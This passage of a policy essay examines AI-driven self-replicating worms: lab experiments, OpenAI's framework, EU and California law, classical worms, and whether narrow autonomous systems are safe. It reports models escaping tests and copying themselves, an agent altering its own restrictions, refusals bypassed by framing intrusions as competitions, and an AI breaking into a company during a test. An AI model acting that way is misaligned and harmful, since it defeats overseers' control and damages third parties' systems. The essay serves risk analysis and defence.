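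Air and colleagues report no reasons for Anthropic's changes, but OpenAI explained its own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses *tracked* categories, which can delay a release until safeguards are in place, only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. *Research* categories are for abilities that do not yet meet these criteria. OpenAI says its threat models for autonomous replication, meaning its accounts of how the ability would lead to severe harm, are not yet mature enough for tracking.

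Fortune (2025) reported that the change split experts, and that some praised the new version for putting more emphasis on autonomous replication. Both sides describe it accurately, because the ability now has its own heading, but the only response listed there is to move it to the tracked categories.

The change also has a limited effect on worms, because a model that spreads by breaking into computers still falls under cybersecurity, which is a tracked category. OpenAI defines autonomous replication as a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, *without* using abilities from a tracked category. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the highest cybersecurity level, Critical, which requires stronger safeguards. The change leaves a gap for models that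 spread without hacking, for example by earning money and renting servers.

Waiting for a mature threat model is risky if the harm would be difficult to reverse, and scattered copies of an AI model could be very difficult to remove. Models are also getting better at replicating. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, whose measurements of this ability rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. However, the institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously in its tests, which supports OpenAI's view that the path from ability to harm is still unclear.

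OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. NotPetya would fall far short, even at the usual estimate of $10 billion.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

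In the meantime, OpenAI has tightened its practices. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says the company now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape containment and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. These measures make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere, however the framework classifies replication.

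### What AI laws say about it

The preamble to the EU's AI Act lists models making copies of themselves among the possible risks of the most powerful general-purpose models. The code of practice that helps companies comply with the act names self-replication as one way people could lose control of a model. Companies that sign the code have to assess that risk, but neither text bans the ability to self-replicate.

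California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, covers models that evade the control of their developer or user and, in some circumstances, models that carry out cyber attacks without meaningful human oversight. The Act doesn't mention self-replication, but a model that escaped and copied itself could fall under either description if it threatened enough harm.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company meets both sets of rules. It sets the threshold for harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. That threshold, which NotPetya's damage would easily have exceeded, is much lower than the one in the *Preparedness Framework*.

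Its definition of loss of control closely follows the European code, but its list of causes omits self-replication and includes self-improvement twice, which may be careless drafting. The highest of its three risk tiers does include a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", which nearly describes a worm. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

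These laws also target very large models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's threshold is 10²⁶. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 27 billion parameters, like the one that spread across four countries in Air and colleagues' test, would therefore need about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 30 trillion tokens, which is below both thresholds.

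### Beyond the reach of AI services

A company that sells access to a model can refuse requests, limit how many each customer makes, monitor for misuse or close accounts. These controls work only when requests pass through the company's computers. A worm that runs an open-weight model on hijacked machines never contacts the company, so Guan and colleagues call such controls "structurally irrelevant" to a worm like theirs.

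The model's own refusals also do little to stop an attacker, even one who doesn't retrain the model. Air and colleagues got past some refusals just by presenting the break-in as a security competition or a safety evaluation.

Commercial controls could still hinder an attacker who wants a stronger commercial model's help in *building* a worm. They could also matter if a worm stole its victims' access keys to commercial services, a tactic that Guan and colleagues deliberately left out of their experiment. But people can develop a worm without these services. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting a GPU that can run the smaller models at $1 to $2 an hour.

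The remaining measures depend on many different people:

- **Developers of open-weight models** can test them before release, when they can still withhold them. Guan and colleagues want these tests to include the supporting software an attacker would use.
- **Operators of GPU servers** can watch for large file transfers, unusual processor use and model software that nobody installed on purpose. Guan and colleagues estimate that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them with enough memory to run their worm's model.
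- **Software makers and owners** can shorten the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and the installation of a patch. Guan and colleagues recommend automating the checks that a patch works, because owners often have to test one before they can install it safely.
- **Police and prosecutors** can pursue whoever releases a worm, though this does nothing to stop the copies already running.

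The second measure can work only if organisations detect intrusions faster. Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of 10 days, while the Toronto worm took over half of its undefended network in about five days.

Researchers have not agreed on how much to publish about such worms. Guan and colleagues withheld their code and some of their methods, informed the Canadian government, and are setting up a process to give vetted researchers access. They also want independent experts to review how such experiments are contained, separately from the science. Air and colleagues published their experimental set-up, including the prompts. Publishing these details lets others check the results and build defences, but nobody can take them back if someone uses them to build a worm.

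## Do the worms refute the idea that narrow autonomous systems are safe?

The four best-known worms differed in what their authors wanted, how they went beyond it, and what ended them.

| Worm | Intended scope | What went beyond intention | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | As many machines as possible | Speed, and the overload that followed | Repairs that administrators worked out and shared in about a day |
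| Stuxnet | Sabotage at one plant | Place, though its developers probably foresaw some of the spread | Nothing quickly; its expiry date came two years after its discovery |
| WannaCry | No chosen target | Unclear, because nobody knows what its authors expected | A stranger registered a domain, which halted most of the damage |
| NotPetya | Ukraine | Place, though its attackers probably didn't mind | Nothing in time; victims rebuilt their systems |

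Of the four worms, only Stuxnet and NotPetya had chosen targets, and both spread beyond them. WannaCry had no chosen target, and Morris wanted his worm to spread widely but misjudged how often it would copy itself.

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) distinguish an attacker's aim from foreseen and unforeseen side effects. They think the WannaCry attackers wanted money and foresaw severe economic harm, while the NotPetya attackers wanted to hurt Ukraine and did not foresee the harm to Russian companies. By the same distinction, some of Stuxnet's worldwide spread was a foreseen side effect.

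They also say that NotPetya's developers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, since nobody has reported that the worm checked its location. But NotPetya did not attack random internet addresses as WannaCry did, and Halstead and Righetti think a simple change would have let it do so. Leaving that ability out kept the worm mostly to networks with some link to Ukraine, which included those of Maersk and Merck.

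What the four cases do have in common is that none of the authors is known to have called the worm back.

### The argument from the worms

The case against relying on narrowness runs as follows:

1. Classical worms are narrow, because each does a small, fixed set of tasks.
2. They are autonomous, because they spread without anyone directing each step.
3. Some of them caused serious harm around the world.
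4. Therefore, being narrow does not limit how far an autonomous program's harm can reach.

One good example is enough to support the conclusion, and WannaCry and NotPetya are much better examples than Morris and Stuxnet. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at roughly $1 billion to $4 billion for WannaCry and $3 billion to $10 billion for NotPetya, though the top figure for NotPetya relies on the doubtful estimate of losses among the victims' customers. Morris and Stuxnet are poor examples because the Morris worm ran on a small network used mostly by researchers, and nobody has reported sabotage by Stuxnet outside Iran.

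The argument doesn't show that narrow autonomous programs are usually dangerous. These worms are famous because they did damage, while programs that bid in auctions without causing harm don't make the news. Halstead and Righetti count only two worms since 2009 that damaged data and cost at least $1 billion, or about one every eight years.

### Four replies

#### People chose to release them

People launched every worm in the table, so it may seem unfair to count them as evidence against narrow software. In AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), Varun Chandrasekaran makes a related point about current threats, that "a malicious human being is now supercharged with AI", but he doesn't use it to defend narrow systems.

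The reply identifies who is to blame, but a safety rule also has to account for how much harm a program can do after someone releases it. Morris released his worm deliberately but did not intend to overload thousands of machines. WannaCry's developers may not even have chosen when to release it. According to Halstead and Righetti, Marcus Hutchins thinks flaws in the code suggest that it leaked early.

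The reply would be more reassuring if few people were willing to release a worm. Halstead and Righetti list 17 major worms, 13 of which appeared between 1999 and 2004. They attribute eight of those 13 to lone hackers, though most of these attributions are tentative. They distrust the damage figures in the dataset behind the list, but they accept the decline after 2004 because worms became much harder to write once email filters and regular patches were common. They cite an estimate that the email worm ILOVEYOU took one person about two weeks of work in 2000. They think WannaCry and NotPetya each took at least a year of work at a state's level of skill.

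Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle today is one narrow skill, developing what they call elite exploits. These take control of widely used software without the victim doing anything, as the leaked NSA exploit did in WannaCry and NotPetya.

In a survey, security experts and skilled forecasters considered a scenario in which freely available AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such exploits within three months. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Only 21 people took part in the first round, and nobody can check a forecast about an imagined scenario. The result still weakens the reply, because it suggests that such worms have been rare more for lack of skill than for lack of willing people.

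#### The systems were unpatched and alike

A worm's reach depends on the computers around it. WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers, but some 400 million ran versions of Windows that it could have attacked if nobody had patched them. Halstead and Righetti calculate that the same program could in principle have infected up to 1,700 times as many machines, and it would have been just as narrow.

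This reply therefore supports the argument's conclusion. A regulator can examine a program to find out what it does to one machine, but the number of machines it reaches depends on how well other people maintain their computers, which the developer doesn't control and may not know.

The reply does point to a remedy, updating software promptly, that works however the program is classified. After Microsoft made automatic updates the default for Windows XP in 2004, the share of users with an up-to-date system rose from 5 to 90 per cent, according to figures cited by Halstead and Righetti. In 2021, when attackers were breaking into Microsoft Exchange mail servers, owners patched 80 per cent of the servers within ten days.

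Cheap household devices are a harder problem. The security expert Bruce Schneier says in Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* that owners cannot patch a home router, for example, and can only replace it.

#### The damage was limited and people repaired it

Most sites had removed the Morris worm within two days. After NotPetya, Maersk reinstalled its computers in ten days, and nobody has established that WannaCry or NotPetya killed anyone.

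Luck did a lot to limit the damage from these worms. Whoever wrote WannaCry probably did not intend it to have a kill switch. NotPetya nearly wiped all of Maersk's data, according to Halstead and Righetti, and one backup server in Ghana survived only because of a power cut there.

They estimate that worst-case versions of WannaCry or NotPetya could have caused about $100 billion in damage in 2017. Their own simple calculations range from $6 billion to about $3 trillion, and they reject the upper end for two reasons:

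- Defenders would have had time to disconnect and patch machines as the worm ran out of easy victims.
- Losses don't rise in step with infections, since a company may have to shut down when only a tenth of its computers are infected.

They give more weight to scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's, in which a worm encrypts roughly 30 to 73 million computers and costs $85 to $193 billion. These scenarios aren't a close match, because the imagined worm spreads between companies by email.

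A loss of $100 billion would be about an eighth of 1 per cent of the world's annual output. That would be terrible for the victims, but the world would recover. Narrowness helps to limit the damage, because a worm that can only destroy data can't do worse than destroy all the data it reaches. The reply is therefore a good one against anyone who thinks classical worms are as dangerous as superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the limit is low.

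#### Aguirre claims lower risk, not safety

The best reply is that Aguirre never says narrow systems are harmless. He calls the dangers of Tool AI "risks we can govern". Refuting the claim that narrow systems are less dangerous on average would require comparing how often narrow and general systems cause harm, and four worms chosen for their notoriety can't provide that comparison.

The worms do expose a weakness in his proposed rules, because a program could meet the safe-harbour condition for narrow systems and still spread to every vulnerable machine it can reach.

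Aguirre could answer that he also wants guarantees for autonomous systems. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay, he suggests proving mathematically that a program has certain properties, for example that a person can shut it down. He says this is already possible for fairly short programs and simple properties.

In principle, someone could have proved that Stuxnet's main payload would run only where its target check succeeded. But a proof about a program doesn't establish how many machines it will infect, or whether a stop signal will get through a firewall. Proving that the Morris worm followed its thinning rule would not have helped, because the rule was bad. A useful guarantee for a worm would also have to cover the network, and nobody can prove much about a network of computers that belong to strangers.

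### Whether an AI-driven worm is narrow

A worm that runs on a language model still has a single job, and its designers can divide that job into narrow parts. Clark describes the Toronto worm's harness, in which one step makes a plan, another compares it with what the worm has already tried, and another selects a tool. Each step gets only the instructions and tools it needs.

Prewritten functions also help with the copying, so the step that makes the program a worm relies partly on ordinary software. The model contributes most to the break-in. By Clark's figures, the worm succeeded about 80 per cent of the time at finding a vulnerability, 53 per cent at exploiting it and 88 per cent at copying itself.

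Even so, "general" is the better description. Aguirre defines narrow AI as a system deliberately trained for one task or a small set of tasks, which needs retraining for new ones. The Toronto worm devised new attacks without retraining. Its harness limits what the worm uses the model for, but the same model could write letters or summarise reports in a different harness.

If that is right, the laboratory results count against general models that anyone can run without supervision. This is close to Aguirre's own position. He wants strong restrictions on what developers may release publicly, because users can usually remove the safeguards from an open model. The results don't count against the safe harbour for narrow systems. Only classical worms do, and only by analogy, because they aren't AI. The Toronto worm doesn't prove that narrow AI is dangerous, because its danger comes from its generality.

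The laboratory results reveal a gap in a different part of the safe harbour. A system can qualify solely because it uses little computing power, and the model that copied itself across four countries probably needed only about a twentieth of the highest training threshold that Aguirre's rules would allow. Its developer could therefore escape strict liability even though the model is not narrow.

A small model trained only to break into computers and copy itself would be a narrow autonomous AI system. None of the three laboratory tests reported using one. Anthropic found that the small general models it tested could not complete the cycle without help, but specialised training might change that. If it did, that would be direct evidence against the idea that narrow autonomous systems are safe.

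### Which ways of stopping a worm would still work

#### Remedies that an adaptive worm weakens

A single patch is much less effective against an adaptive worm, which can devise another attack when the first fails. An expert quoted in Scientific American considers AI-driven worms especially dangerous for this reason.

Heinemeyer, a security specialist quoted in Raconteur, is more hopeful, expecting that an attacker could use an AI worm only once because people would then "immunise themselves". This is doubtful even for classical worms, since NotPetya successfully used the same exploit as WannaCry less than seven weeks later. Immunity to an adaptive worm would be even harder to achieve, because protection against one of its attacks might not work against the next.

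A single off switch is also less likely to work. In CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*, Anthropic warns that there would be "no centralized point to shut off". This applies to a worm that carries its own model. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes another possible design, in which the worm steals people's credentials for commercial AI services and uses a model there. The AI company could cut off the worm's access by cancelling the stolen credentials, but would have to keep doing so if the worm kept stealing more.

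The author's own limits become less reliable too. The agent in the Toronto tests, for example, sometimes altered its own restrictions.

#### Remedies that remain

Separating networks still works, because even an adaptive worm can't attack a machine it has no route to. But the separation has to be complete, because an adaptive worm is more likely than a classical one to find a forgotten connection or a password that works on machines in both networks.

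The worm still needs machines that can run a model, and large transfers can reveal it. TechRadar reports that such a worm would have to spread more slowly to avoid detection, which helps defenders.

Defenders can also look for what a worm does instead of what its code looks like. Halstead and Righetti say that modern security software does this, so it might notice a computer that suddenly starts scanning its network even if the worm's code is new. In an October 2026 article carried by Formosa Deportiva, an Argentine website, Jonas Guan, a co-author of the Toronto study, says that worms behave in predictable ways that defenders can block at several layers, and that an AI worm should not top anyone's list of AI fears. Other experts in the article say that strong passwords and two-factor authentication would stop most worms.

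An adaptive worm weakens remedies that one person can find and everyone can use, such as WannaCry's kill-switch domain. Most of the remaining remedies require many owners to protect their own machines, and WannaCry still circulates nine years later partly because many have not. Halstead and Righetti's damage estimates don't show how much this would matter, because they exclude worms that change their own code after release.

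### Other ways to judge a system

A rule could depend on whether a system copies itself to other people's machines, whether it can act on outside systems, or whether someone can recall it. "Recall" here means stopping the running copies, not undoing the damage. The table applies these criteria to some of the worms and to systems that are not worms.

| System | Narrow? | Copies itself to other people's machines? | Acts on outside systems? | Can someone recall it? |
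|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding bot | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Xerox worm | Yes | No, only within the research centre | No | Yes |
| Morris worm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stuxnet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only some copies |
| WannaCry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly, probably by accident |
| NotPetya | Yes | Yes | Yes | No known way |
| AI-driven worm carrying its own model | No | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
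| Claude Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test | No | No | Yes | Yes, after it had done harm |

Self-propagation distinguishes NotPetya from the auction bot, since both are narrow. The criterion has to be limited to programs that spread to other people's machines, because organisations may have good reasons to run self-copying programs on their own computers, as Xerox did. It would still miss an AI agent that breaks into a company without copying itself, as Mythos 5 did, and a tool that only develops exploits, which could give a worm's author the hardest part of the worm. Aguirre would already apply stricter rules to an expert virology system because of its purpose, and he could treat an expert exploit-development system the same way.

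**Access to outside systems** covers Mythos 5, but it also covers the auction bot and any assistant that can use the web. It is too broad for a ban and works better as a reason to examine a system more closely. Whether a system has this access also depends on how people set it up. Anthropic thought its test models had no internet access, so it would have wrongly said that they couldn't reach outside systems.

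**Recall** is the hardest to demonstrate. A stop signal has to reach every copy quickly. NotPetya infected 20,000 of Merck's computers in five minutes, so a recall that required people to meet first would have come too late. Aguirre requires a non-removable off-switch only for systems that are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, so the requirement would not cover a narrow program that spreads by itself. Anthropic's researchers, quoted by CBS News, say people should try to keep self-copying AI from spreading but also prepare for a world where such programs "are here to stay". If they are right, rules that apply before release matter more than a promise to recall the program afterwards.

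The simplest way to fix Aguirre's safe harbour would be to exclude any system that can install itself on other people's machines without their consent. This would barely affect ordinary narrow tools, which have no need to do so. For autonomous systems that copy themselves with consent, the safe harbour could also require a tested way to recall the copies.

#### Worms for good ends

A ban on all self-copying programs would also rule out useful ones. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA and later President Biden's National Cyber Director, suggested that worms could also serve "benevolent purposes", in the words of the reporter whose article Formosa Deportiva carried. Inglis himself said that the better question is "how we will employ them, counter them", or combine them with other technologies. "Employ" could mean either repairing computers or spying.

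Inglis also said that "several breakout events" had settled whether AI worms are plausible. In the publicly reported incidents, agents got out of tests but did not copy themselves to their victims' machines, so the laboratory worms are better evidence for his conclusion.

Clark thinks people may need to release AI agents onto the internet as "white blood cells" against hostile ones, though he doesn't say that these agents would have to copy themselves. If they entered computers without the owners' permission, they would raise the same objections as Welchia, the 2003 worm that removed Blaster. They also couldn't install a patch that a device's maker never wrote. A rule requiring consent would still allow a defensive worm to spread among computers whose owners had signed up for it.
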